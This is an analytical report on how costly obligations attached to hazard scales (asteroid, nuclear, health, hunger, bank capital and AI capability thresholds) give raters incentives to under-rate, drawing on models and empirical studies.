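# How costly obligations push hazard ratings down

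## Hazard ratings and the obligations attached to them

A hazard rating is a level on a published scale of how dangerous a thing or an event is. Astronomers rate asteroids, governments rate nuclear accidents, and banks, credit rating agencies and the companies that build large AI models have their own scales. A threshold is the line on a scale above which the next level applies. Some scales only help people understand a danger. Others have attached obligations, which are duties or restrictions that take effect when a rating reaches a certain level. For example, a town may have to evacuate, a bank may have to hold more capital, or a company may be barred from releasing a product. These obligations usually cost somebody money.

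Suppose an inspector can rate a dam as sound, poor or unsafe, and the law requires the owner of an unsafe dam to lower the reservoir. The inspector is the rater, the person or body that assigns the level. The owner, who loses the water and pays for the repairs, is the cost bearer. If the owner employs the inspector, the two roles nearly merge. If the inspector's own evidence points to "unsafe" but the inspector reports "poor", the dam has been under-rated. Under-rating means assigning a lower hazard level than the rater's own evidence supports, whether on purpose or through biased judgement. It depends on the evidence the rater had at the time, so if a dam collapses after a rating of "sound" that the evidence supported, the inspector made a mistake but did not under-rate the dam.

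This report examines the claim that costly obligations push hazard ratings down because those who would have to meet them try to get a lower rating, delay the higher one, or have the threshold moved. Asteroid ratings are a useful starting point because a high rating has very few consequences.

### The Torino scale

The Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain collision, global catastrophe). CNEOS, the NASA center that tracks near-Earth objects, describes it as mainly a tool for public communication and notes that it does not reflect the time left before a possible impact.

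Two numbers fix the level: the probability of impact, p, and the energy the impact would release, E, in megatons of TNT. An object below 1 megaton stays at level 0 whatever its probability. Once p reaches 1%, an object between 1 and 100 megatons is at level 3 and a larger one is at level 4 or above. From 99% upwards the collision counts as certain, and the level is 8, 9 or 10. Below 1% the thresholds slope, so that a bigger impact needs a smaller probability to reach the same level. Level 1 begins where

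(log₁₀E + 1)/3 + (log₁₀p + 2)/2 = 0.

For an impact of 10 megatons, roughly what a 60-metre rock would deliver at a typical speed, the first term is 2/3, so level 1 begins at a probability of about 1 in 2,200. The line for level 2 has the same form, with (log₁₀E − 2)/3 as its first term. At 10 megatons, level 2 would begin at a probability of 4.6%, but anything from 1% up is already level 3, so an object of this size goes straight from level 1 to level 3.

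Three centers do the calculation: CNEOS, the European Space Agency's (ESA) coordination center for near-Earth objects, and NEODyS, an orbit service based in Italy. They use positions that observers around the world send to a shared clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Once a center has calculated the probability and energy, the formula determines the level. Before that, the center uses some judgement in deciding how much weight to give each observation and which ones to discard.

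### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that, right after the discovery announcement, all three centers identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid reached level 1 on 29 December and level 3 on 27 January 2025, the day its impact probability crossed 1%, according to *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), meeting notes from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers and modelers that the United Nations recommended. Only two objects had gone above level 1 before, 2004 VD17 at level 2 and Apophis at level 4, by the count in *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on old images of the asteroid.

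The probability kept rising until it peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It was below 1% by 21 February and 0.004% two days later. Such a rise and collapse is normal in these calculations and does not indicate a mistake. Early on, the region where the asteroid might be on the critical date is far wider than the Earth. New observations shrink that region, and as long as the Earth remains inside it, the Earth fills a growing share of it and the probability rises. Eventually the region either narrows to the Earth or no longer includes it. According to Micheli and colleagues, observations in the second half of February, most of them from the largest ground-based telescopes, settled the question. Level 3 was the correct rating on January's evidence, and the published definition of that level includes the expectation that new observations will most likely return the object to 0.

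What did level 3 oblige anyone to do? Strictly speaking, nothing. The duties depend on separate criteria, which the network and its sister body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG, a forum of space agencies), set out in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

| Action | Probability | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 m | any |
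| Countries should begin preparedness planning on the ground | above 10% | above 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG should start planning mission options | above 1% | above 50 m | within 50 years |

These rules don't mention the Torino level, though the 1% threshold serves two purposes. The two bodies explained that figure as a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late.

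IAWN issued its warning on 29 January, two days after the probability crossed 1%. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability at 1.3% and the most likely size at 40 to 90 meters; ESA (2025) published 1.2% for the same day. The UN's space office, which had never received such a notice before, passed it to national delegations. On 4 February, IAWN's steering committee decided to write again if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February.

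The asteroid met the probability and time conditions for mission planning, but the range of its estimated size extended to both sides of the 50-meter threshold. SMPAG's steering committee conferred by video at the end of January and agreed that it was too early to start. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that the James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at 60 meters, give or take 7, which is above the threshold, but by then nobody needed a mission. There is no sign that the agencies understated the size to save money, and with almost eight years left, waiting a few weeks did little harm. Still, the cheap duty to send a letter took effect almost automatically, while the more expensive duty to plan a mission depended on a judgement, and the agencies chose to wait.

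Even the Torino scale gives raters a mild reason to keep ratings low. A high rating takes up scarce time on large telescopes and can embarrass the people who publish it. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, complained that notices of very unlikely impacts had frightened the public. Donald Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object group, said that announcing a possible impact and withdrawing it the next day hurt the program's credibility. Both remarks appear in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, on the 2005 rewording of the scale, which among other things relabeled level 1 as "normal". But raters have little room to lower a rating, because three centers calculate from shared observations, and a center that lowered its estimate would soon have to explain why the other two disagreed. IAWN noted that while the impact probability of 2024 YR4 was near 0.5% and rising, the three centers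 compared results and reviewed data weights, rejected observations and timing errors together.

### Nuclear events and disease outbreaks

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, from anomaly to major accident, plus a level 0 for events of no safety significance. Each step up represents a roughly tenfold increase in severity. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990. Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the rater considers three things: harm to people and the environment, damage to the radiological barriers inside a facility, and loss of "defence in depth", the layered safety provisions that should keep a fault from becoming an accident. The event receives the highest of the three ratings. Loss of defence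 in depth alone cannot raise an event above level 3. Chernobyl is rated level 7 and Three Mile Island level 5.

Each state decides whether to rate an event on its territory, and states differ in who sets the rating. In Britain the plant operator proposes the level. A national officer, an inspector at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), makes the final decision, but ONR's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale* (2021) tells that officer to impose a rating only as a last resort. In the United States the regulator, the NRC, does not require plant operators to classify events on INES, and sends ratings to the IAEA itself.

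An event's INES level has almost no legal consequences. In its manual, the IAEA encourages states to share information about events at level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible. The British procedure uses the same threshold. Levels 0 and 1 need no further action, while level 2 leads to a detailed form, a government review and publication. IAEA's *The INES Scale* warns against using the scale to decide on emergency measures such as evacuation, or using those measures to determine the rating. A higher level does bring bad publicity for an operator and its government, which is relevant to judging the ratings Japan gave the Fukushima accident in 2011.

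A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal declaration by the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO). The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, set three criteria: the event is extraordinary, it threatens other states through international spread, and it may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General hears from a committee of outside experts and the affected state, then decides alone. The PHEIC was the only level of alert under the Regulations until September 2025, when amendments took effect that added a higher one, the pandemic emergency. A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding under the Regulations. Before any declaration, however, a state has a binding duty to report a potential PHEIC within 24 hours of assessing the event. The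 greater harm to the affected country comes from actions the treaty does not require. Other governments may close borders or stop buying its goods, often against WHO advice, and the country bears the loss. This was already a concern before the WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic a PHEIC in 2014.

### Who rates and who pays

All three of these scales are officially meant to inform people. Other ratings have consequences attached to them. A bank's value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss it expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as 1%, and regulators have used it to set how much capital the bank must hold. A credit rating is formally an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, but lenders and regulators have written the grades into contracts and rules. AI developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which they say stronger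 safeguards are needed. In the table below, "higher" always means more dangerous, so a "higher" credit rating is a worse grade.

| Rating | Who rates | What a higher level sets off | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | CNEOS, ESA and NEODyS, separately | Public attention and more observations; warnings follow separate rules | Observatories and space agencies, lightly |
| INES | The state concerned, sometimes starting from the operator's proposal | Publicity; from level 2, a voluntary report to other states | The operator and its government, mostly in reputation |
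| PHEIC | The Director-General of the WHO | Non-binding recommendations; in practice, sometimes travel and trade restrictions | Mainly the affected country |
| Bank risk models | The bank, using a model its supervisor has approved | A larger capital requirement | The bank and its shareholders |
| Credit ratings | A rating agency, usually for a fee from the borrower | Dearer borrowing, demands for collateral, forced sales by some investors | The borrower and some holders of its debt |
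| AI capability thresholds | Usually the developer of the model | Tighter security and safeguards, limits on release, sometimes a pause | The developer |

The bank and the AI developer each rate the hazard and bear the cost of the obligations attached to the rating. The credit rating agency is a separate firm, but its customer bears the cost. Outsiders also cannot easily check the evidence these raters use. Anyone with a good telescope could look for the asteroid 2024 YR4, but few people outside a bank can rerun its risk model, and few outside an AI company can test its models before release.

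A cost bearer can seek a lower level in several ways. The most direct is to understate the measurement, which is easiest where nobody else can take it. If an outside body assigns the level, the cost bearer can try to influence that body, for instance by threatening to take its business to a competitor or, if it is a government, by applying diplomatic pressure. The rater can also select the evidence by running the tests that are likely to come out low, putting less effort into the others, or setting a worrying result aside as preliminary. This is harder to detect because every reported number may be true.

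A rater can also delay without saying anything false. They can always ask for one more study, and each week of waiting postpones the obligations attached to the higher level. Outsiders will struggle to object, since waiting for better data is sometimes the right decision, as it was for the mission planners in February 2025. Finally, whoever writes the scale can change the threshold so that the same evidence produces a lower rating. The measurement can then be accurate, public and prompt, and strictly speaking nobody has under-rated anything.

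## When a rater gains by choosing the lower level

Whether a rater gains from any of these tactics depends on what the rater could lose at each level. In the dam example, suppose that the owner does the rating and that the scale has only two levels, with the duty to lower the reservoir and make repairs attached to the upper one. Let p be the owner's honest probability that the dam belongs in the upper level. Declaring that level costs the owner K. If the owner stays at the lower level and the danger is real, the owner loses H in damaged property, fines, lawsuits and reputation. Assume that the obligation, once it applies, prevents the harm.

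The owner is choosing between a certain cost, K, and an expected loss, p × H. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

p > K/H.

The same reasoning applies to society as a whole. If C is the total cost of the obligation to everybody, and S is the total harm if the danger is real and nobody acts, a declaration is better for society when p > C/S. Meteorologists have long used this kind of rule to decide when protection against bad weather is worth its cost, and volcanologists have proposed it for evacuations. But the numbers in the formula are different for the owner and for society, mainly because most of the harm from a dam failure falls on people downstream.

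### The gap between the rater's line and society's

Suppose repairs cost $100 million and the owner pays for all of them, so K and C are both $100 million. A failure would cost the owner $500 million and do $10 billion of harm in total. The owner's line is then a 20% chance of failure, and society's is 1%. If the published threshold for the upper level is also 1%, the owner gains by under-rating any dam whose chance of failure is between 1% and 20%. At 10%, for instance, staying at the lower level saves the owner $100 million and adds an expected loss of $50 million, for a net gain of $50 million. The total expected harm is $1 billion, ten times the cost of the repairs that would prevent it.

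A cheaper obligation only partly helps. If the repairs cost a quarter as much and still prevent the harm, the owner's line falls to 5% and society's to 0.25%, so the owner now declares the dam at 10%. But the owner's line is still twenty times society's, because when the owner pays the whole cost, the ratio between the two lines is S/H, which doesn't depend on the repair cost. A dam at 0.5% is now worth repairing for society, which it wasn't at the old price, but the owner will not declare it.

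Fines or liability that raise H to $2 billion also lower the owner's line to 5%, while society's stays at 1%. The two lines meet only if H reaches $10 billion or someone else pays all but $5 million of the repair bill.

In practice H is limited, since a company cannot lose more than it has. A dam owner with only $200 million to lose would have a line of 50%. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) models banks that report their own risk and assumes that a bank's payoff cannot fall below zero, which caps the penalty a regulator can use. Without a penalty, every bank in the model would report the lowest possible risk.

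Society's line is less certain than the formula suggests. If the repairs would prevent only half the harm, both lines double. If people stop obeying warnings after repeated false alarms, a line somewhat above C/S may do more good. A rater who waits for stronger evidence is therefore not always protecting itself.

### When a high rating pays

A rater can also benefit from giving a high rating. A government may receive aid, an AI company may gain publicity from announcing that its model is dangerous, and an official who has issued a warning is protected from blame if things go wrong. If this benefit is B, the rater's line becomes (K − B)/H. With B at $60 million, the dam owner's line drops from 20% to 8%. At $95 million, it matches society's 1%. Above that, the owner over-rates, declaring dams dangerous that society would leave alone. Once B exceeds K, the owner declares every dam dangerous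 regardless of the evidence.

| Case | K − B ($ million) | H ($ million) | Rater's line | Society's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 500 | 20% | 1% |
| Obligation costs a quarter as much | 25 | 500 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Heavier loss for a missed hazard | 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 1% |
| Owner has little to lose | 100 | 200 | 50% | 1% |
| High rating brings in $60 million | 40 | 500 | 8% | 1% |

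Costly obligations push ratings down only when the cost outweighs what the rater gains from the higher level. Many raters face pressure in both directions, and the two pressures won't necessarily balance at the correct level.

### Raters who depend on the cost bearer

An outside inspector who rates the dam pays nothing towards the repairs but can lose the owner's business. Suppose the inspector expects $2 million in future fees from this owner and thinks that a declaration would carry a 50% chance of losing them. The inspector's K is then $1 million. If a dam fails after a low rating, the inspector loses $10 million in damages and reputation, so the inspector's line is 10%. These sums are much smaller than the owner's, but the line depends only on the ratio of K to the loss from a failure. The owner can also raise the inspector's line by offering more work. At a probability of 10%, a low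 rating is worth $50 million to the owner, who can easily afford to do this. If the owner triples the fees at stake, the inspector's line rises to 30%, which is higher than the owner's.

Experts seem to favor the side that hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard scales of the risk of reoffending. They told some that they were working for the defense and others for the prosecution. Experts who thought they were working for the defense tended to give lower scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, each expert received $400 and met an actor playing a lawyer, who made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.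 The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the friendly lawyer mattered more.

Data from real trials could not have shown whether working for one side biases experts, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that a pattern of partiality in actual cases does not reveal its cause. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves. With hazard ratings, though, selection alone can push ratings down, because an owner who can choose among inspectors can hire the one who honestly sees the least danger, without corrupting anyone.

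### Motivated reasoning

A rater can also come to believe the convenient answer, rather than knowing the honest probability and ignoring it as in the cases so far. This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they would like to be true while feeling impartial. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes motivated reasoning in expert witnesses partly to a feeling of belonging to the team and partly to tunnel vision, in which experts stress the evidence that suits their side and disregard the rest.

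In the dam example, a deceitful owner believes the probability is 10% but reports the lower level. Another owner also reports the lower level, but sincerely believes the probability is 0.5%, having looked harder for reassuring evidence than for worrying evidence. Outsiders who see only the ratings cannot tell these owners apart, and in both cases a larger K makes a low rating more likely.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people could set such a bias aside when accuracy earned them money. Participants in groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all read the same information about a company for sale. The agents then privately gave the experimenters a valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the one made by a panel of accounting and finance professors, who had valued the company at $14 million.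 The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, gave valuations that favoured their own side.

The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because the bonus for accuracy was only $3 and there were only 56 agents. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five deliberately ambiguous accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who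 imagined working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but the auditors had no real client and no fee to lose.

Motivated reasoning makes a large H less effective. The threat of a fine deters an owner who knows the dam is dangerous much more than one who sincerely thinks it is sound and so never expects to pay. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the underlying process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

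### Bunching below a threshold

Outsiders cannot observe a rater's honest probability, so they have to look for patterns across many ratings. One such pattern is bunching, in which unusually many reported values fall just below a threshold that triggers costly obligations, and unusually few fall just above it. This happens because a rater whose measurement comes out slightly above the threshold needs only a small adjustment to get below it, and small adjustments are the easiest to defend.

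To measure bunching, economists estimate what the distribution would look like if nobody had adjusted their values. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers keep their transactions under banks' alert thresholds, sets out the two usual assumptions. The first is that people move values in only one direction and by a limited amount, and the second is that values far from the threshold are a good guide to what the distribution near it would have been. In the model of tax audits in *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), strategic bunching appears on the side of the threshold that avoids an audit, and a cluster on the other side needs a different explanation.

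Colombian public purchasing is an extreme case. Officials there estimate the value of a contract themselves, and the estimate determines which purchasing rules apply. According to *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), 86% of the contracts valued at the threshold for small purchases or up to 5% below it would not have been in that range if contract values were distributed smoothly. The share is still 82% without the roughly 12,600 contracts exactly on the threshold, which the law allows.

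Bunching can be innocent. Thresholds are often round numbers, which people tend to report anyway. One way to check is to see whether the cluster moves when the threshold does. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) applies this check to a Chinese health insurance scheme. Patients' spending clustered at 600 yuan in 2011, when that was the reimbursement ceiling, and at 800 yuan in 2012, after the ceiling had moved. Neither cluster appeared in the other year, or in a second scheme with much higher ceilings. So the patients were responding to the threshold, but nothing suggests that they were lying, since they could have spent less. Similarly, a dam owner might strengthen a wall just enough to stay out of the upper level, in which case the lower rating would be accurate.

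### A test on hunger ratings

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) rates hunger in an area from phase 1, minimal, to phase 5, famine. Governments and aid agencies use it to direct more than $6 billion of aid a year. An area enters phase 3, "crisis", when at least 20% of its people are in crisis or worse, and this is supposed to bring urgent help. Working groups of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions agree on the ratings in private. Because a higher phase can bring in money, one would expect them to overstate hunger. In more than 20 interviews for *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), people who use or produce the ratings commonly said they suspected inflation.

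Researchers found signs of undercounting in nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They grouped the share of people in crisis into steps of five percentage points. At 15%, the last step below the threshold, they found 46% more assessments than a smooth curve would predict. At 25% and 30%, they found 15% and 19% fewer, respectively. For 1,849 assessments, they also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used. A simple average of those indicators implied 293.1 million people in crisis or worse, but the working groups had counted 226.9 million, about a fifth fewer.

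Raters who might gain from a high figure may still choose a low one because donors pay for the aid and the working groups need donors to believe them. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the committees fear being accused of exaggerating and "when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, the ratings are low because the raters depend on the cost bearer, as the inspector does. But the researchers couldn't observe the meetings. They did find that the undercount grew when the indicators disagreed, which fits both fear of donors and ordinary caution. Leaving out any single indicator did not change the result, so one misleading survey measure probably doesn't explain it. In Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check, working groups may have lowered their figures slightly because they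 expected aid to arrive.

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* gives a rough calculation that the area around the 20% threshold accounted for only about 6.5% of the people missing from the count. A test for bunching would have missed nearly all of the rest, so a smooth distribution is poor evidence that ratings are honest. The test also needs many ratings, so it is of little use for nuclear accidents or AI models, where there are too few cases.

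### Scarce money, wide discretion and honest doubt

The model also implies that bias should grow when the cost bearer is short of money. A $100 million bill is harder on an owner who must borrow at a high rate to pay it, and an owner close to bankruptcy has less to lose if the dam fails. But a struggling owner may also know less about its dams because it has cut monitoring staff, or it may have sold the worst ones, in which case its lower ratings are correct. Following the same owner before and after a financial shock unrelated to dams is therefore more informative than comparing rich owners with poor ones.

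Bias should also be stronger where the rater has more discretion. If the evidence puts the probability between 9% and 11%, the owner in the example can't lower the estimate much. If any figure from 0.5% to 30% is defensible, the owner can pick 0.5% without saying anything plainly false. Consistent with this, the gap between the two sides' forensic experts was much wider on the more subjective of the two scales.

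Honest uncertainty can also produce low ratings. Suppose that 2% of dams of a certain type are dangerous. A test result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous dam as from a sound one raises the probability of danger to 17%. A result from a cruder test that is only three times as likely raises it to just 6%. An honest rater with poor data therefore stays closer to the starting figure, which is low for rare hazards. Honest uncertainty cannot easily explain a bias that changes direction with the incentive. The forensic experts all had the same files, but they gave higher or lower scores depending on who they thought was paying.

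### Low estimates and AI risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raises the same problem for AI developers. Risk thresholds limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, such as the increase in the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon. A company that sets the limit in advance cannot wait to see its estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable, but it then has an incentive to produce a low estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the figures rest mostly on modeling and expert judgment, and companies can exploit that uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". The incentive is weaker when risk estimates only help to set capability thresholds, though the people making the estimates can still see what a high figure would lead to.

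Their argument is about incentives, and they do not accuse any company of distorting its figures. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in more outside assessors and have each one estimate a single step, such as acquiring or releasing a biological weapon. An assessor who sees only one step would struggle to work out which answer keeps the total under the limit.

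For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are less uncertain than estimates of the harm it might cause. This narrows the developer's discretion but leaves K and H unchanged. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, since the estimates are still unreliable. This may reduce the pressure to estimate low, but it also gives the company back some freedom to go ahead despite a high estimate.

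## Bank risk models and capital requirements

A bank that measures its own trading risk is in much the same position as a dam owner who rates their own dam, because the more risk it reports, the more capital it must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank required to hold $300 million in capital keeps that money and can invest it. The requirement is costly because the bank must fund that part of its business with shareholders' money, and banks usually find borrowing cheaper. Sizova gives tax rules and government protections such as deposit insurance as possible reasons, since both favor debt.

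Banking provides better evidence than most fields because ratings can soon be checked against outcomes. Each trading day, a bank forecasts how much it could lose, and a day later it knows how much it lost.

### How reported VaR set the requirement

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the major economies agree on international standards, allowed banks to use their own models for trading risk if their national supervisor approved. According to Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, the capital requirement is the larger of the previous day's value-at-risk (VaR) and the average VaR over the previous 60 days times a multiplier, k, which starts at 3. VaR here is the loss that the bank has a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, as estimated by its model.

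To discourage banks from reporting too little risk, the Committee added a check called backtesting. A supervisor counts the days in the past year, about 250 trading days, on which the bank lost more than its reported one-day VaR. Each such day is an exception. An accurate 99% VaR should produce two or three a year. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) ties the multiplier to the count:

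| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone the bank has to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound, or the multiplier goes up. In the red zone the increase is close to automatic, and the bank must start improving its model at once. The Committee chose the size of each increase to roughly make up for the VaR being too low.

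### What a bank gains by reporting less

Suppose a bank's true VaR is a steady $100 million. If it reports that figure, it needs $300 million of capital. Now suppose it reports $70 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution around zero, the worst 1% of days begin 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A loss 70% as large is only 1.63 standard deviations below, and the bank will exceed it on 5.2% of days, or about 13 days in 250. That puts the bank in the red zone with a multiplier of 4, so it needs 4 × $70 million, or $280 million. Even after the supervisor has caught the error and applied the full increase, the bank holds $20 million less than it would have by telling the truth. (The capital formula uses a ten-day VaR and the backtest a one-day VaR, but banks may scale one from the other, so the 30% understatement carries over.)

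The bank needs even less capital at first. Supervisors count exceptions every quarter, and a bank with a clean record would have only about three in its first quarter of under-reporting. During that time it needs $210 million. It would take around nine months to reach ten exceptions and the full multiplier.

The same calculation for other reported figures shows where the penalty works and where it fails:

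| Reported VaR ($ million) | Expected exceptions a year | Multiplier | Capital ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.00 | 300 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 3.00 or 3.40 | 270 or 306 |
| 80 | 7.8 | 3.75 | 300 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 4.00 | 280 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 4.00 | 200 |

If a bank understates its risk by a fifth, the multiplier corrects its capital requirement, as the Committee intended. But the multiplier cannot exceed 4, so a bank that reports less than three quarters of its true VaR saves capital however many exceptions it has, and the less it reports, the more it saves.

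Chance also makes the test less reliable. By the Committee's figures, a bank with an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If a bank's VaR is about 19% too low, so that it covers only 97% of days, the bank has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. If the VaR covers 98% of days, that chance rises to 43.9%.

The example leaves out the heaviest penalty, which is losing approval to use the model. A supervisor who finds serious problems can move the bank to a standard formula, which usually requires more capital. A bank with 30 exceptions a year would be unlikely to keep its approval. The example also ignores the work of answering a supervisor's questions, and the harm a bank does to itself if its managers use the same VaR to limit what traders may risk. These consequences explain why few banks would report half their true risk. They are less likely to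 deter a bank that understates its risk by 10% or 20% and can blame the markets for its exceptions.

### Falling equity and later exceptions

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks report less risk when capital is most expensive for them. Using financial reports from 2002 to 2013, they collected the VaR and exceptions of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 16 commercial banks and 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

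From 2002 to 2013, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate 99% VaR should produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. In calm years, the banks reported more risk than their losses justified, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of under-rating predicts. A bank in the green zone has a reason to be cautious, since a few unlucky days could bring it extra scrutiny. Some of the apparent caution may also come from the test itself. The Basle Committee warned that if a bank counts steady fee income in its daily results, the fees can hide trading losses that would otherwise be exceptions.

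The researchers then compared each bank's equity-to-assets ratio at the start of a quarter with its number of exceptions during that quarter. Counting exceptions has an advantage over looking at VaR directly. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, but if it measures those risks properly, it should still have one exception in every 100 days. So a bank that takes more risk when it is short of capital would not have more exceptions for that reason alone.

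When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower, it had about 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter, more than twice the average. This estimate compares each bank with its own usual record and adjusts for conditions affecting all banks that quarter, so neither a permanently careless bank nor a general market crash can explain it. Begley and colleagues roughly estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by 20%, which cut its capital requirement for trading risk by a fifth. In 2008 that requirement averaged $1.7 billion for the banks in the sample, or 4.1% of their core capital, so the typical saving would have been around $330 million. That is a useful sum for a bank under pressure, though less than 1% of its core capital.

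The link was stronger where banks had more to gain from under-reporting. It was concentrated in banks whose trading was large relative to their equity, and it nearly doubled after a bank's share price fell by 5% or more, when raising new money from shareholders is hard. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. Reported VaR normally rises after volatile markets, but it rose less at banks with little equity, perhaps because they under-reported risk by choosing gentler assumptions about volatility.

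Some of this could have happened without managers deliberately understating risk. A bank that was badly prepared for the financial crisis would have lost money, which lowers its equity, and would also have had a poor risk model, which produces exceptions. Allowing for each bank's usual record doesn't rule this out, because the bank's model may have failed only in the crisis. Begley and colleagues reply that these were sophisticated banks that updated their models often, and that an honest bank would not keep having exceptions specifically in the quarters after its equity fell.

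### The test at the edge of the yellow zone

To separate poor models from poor incentives, the researchers looked at the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just inside the green zone wants to avoid another exception. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone will face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less reason to avoid one more. The incentive to under-report therefore jumps at the line, but there is no obvious reason for model quality to jump there.

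The researchers sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with up to three could expect to finish the year in the green zone, and banks with four to eight in the yellow. In the next quarter, the green group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the yellow group 2.38. Among banks closer to the threshold, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. An accurate model would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter, so the green group was somewhat too cautious and the yellow group was far too optimistic. In the yellow group, the rise in exceptions was larger at banks with low equity.

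This is the most inventive part of the study, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 of the 445 observations were in the yellow group. Exceptions also cluster, because a turbulent market or a faulty model can last for several quarters. A bank with five recent exceptions is therefore likely to have more next quarter than a bank with one. The comparison near the line reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The link between equity and exceptions is better supported than the claim that the jump at the line proves what causes that link.

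### Several banks, one borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often form a group, called a syndicate, to lend to the same company through one shared loan. Since the Basel II rules, banks have been able to use their own models for loans too. When they do, Plosser and Santos explain in slides on their research, the capital a bank needs for a loan depends on its own estimates of how likely the borrower is to default, how much the bank would lose, and how much the borrower would owe at the time. Two banks in the same syndicate should give similar estimates of the borrower's chance of default, and any difference can't be due to one bank having riskier customers.

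Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, even after accounting for each bank's usual tendency to estimate high or low. The pattern was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge, where a low estimate saves the most capital or is easiest to defend. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that banks' estimates of the chance of default, averaged over a portfolio, differed by up to one percentage point. That is a wide gap because most corporate borrowers have only a small chance of defaulting in a given year.

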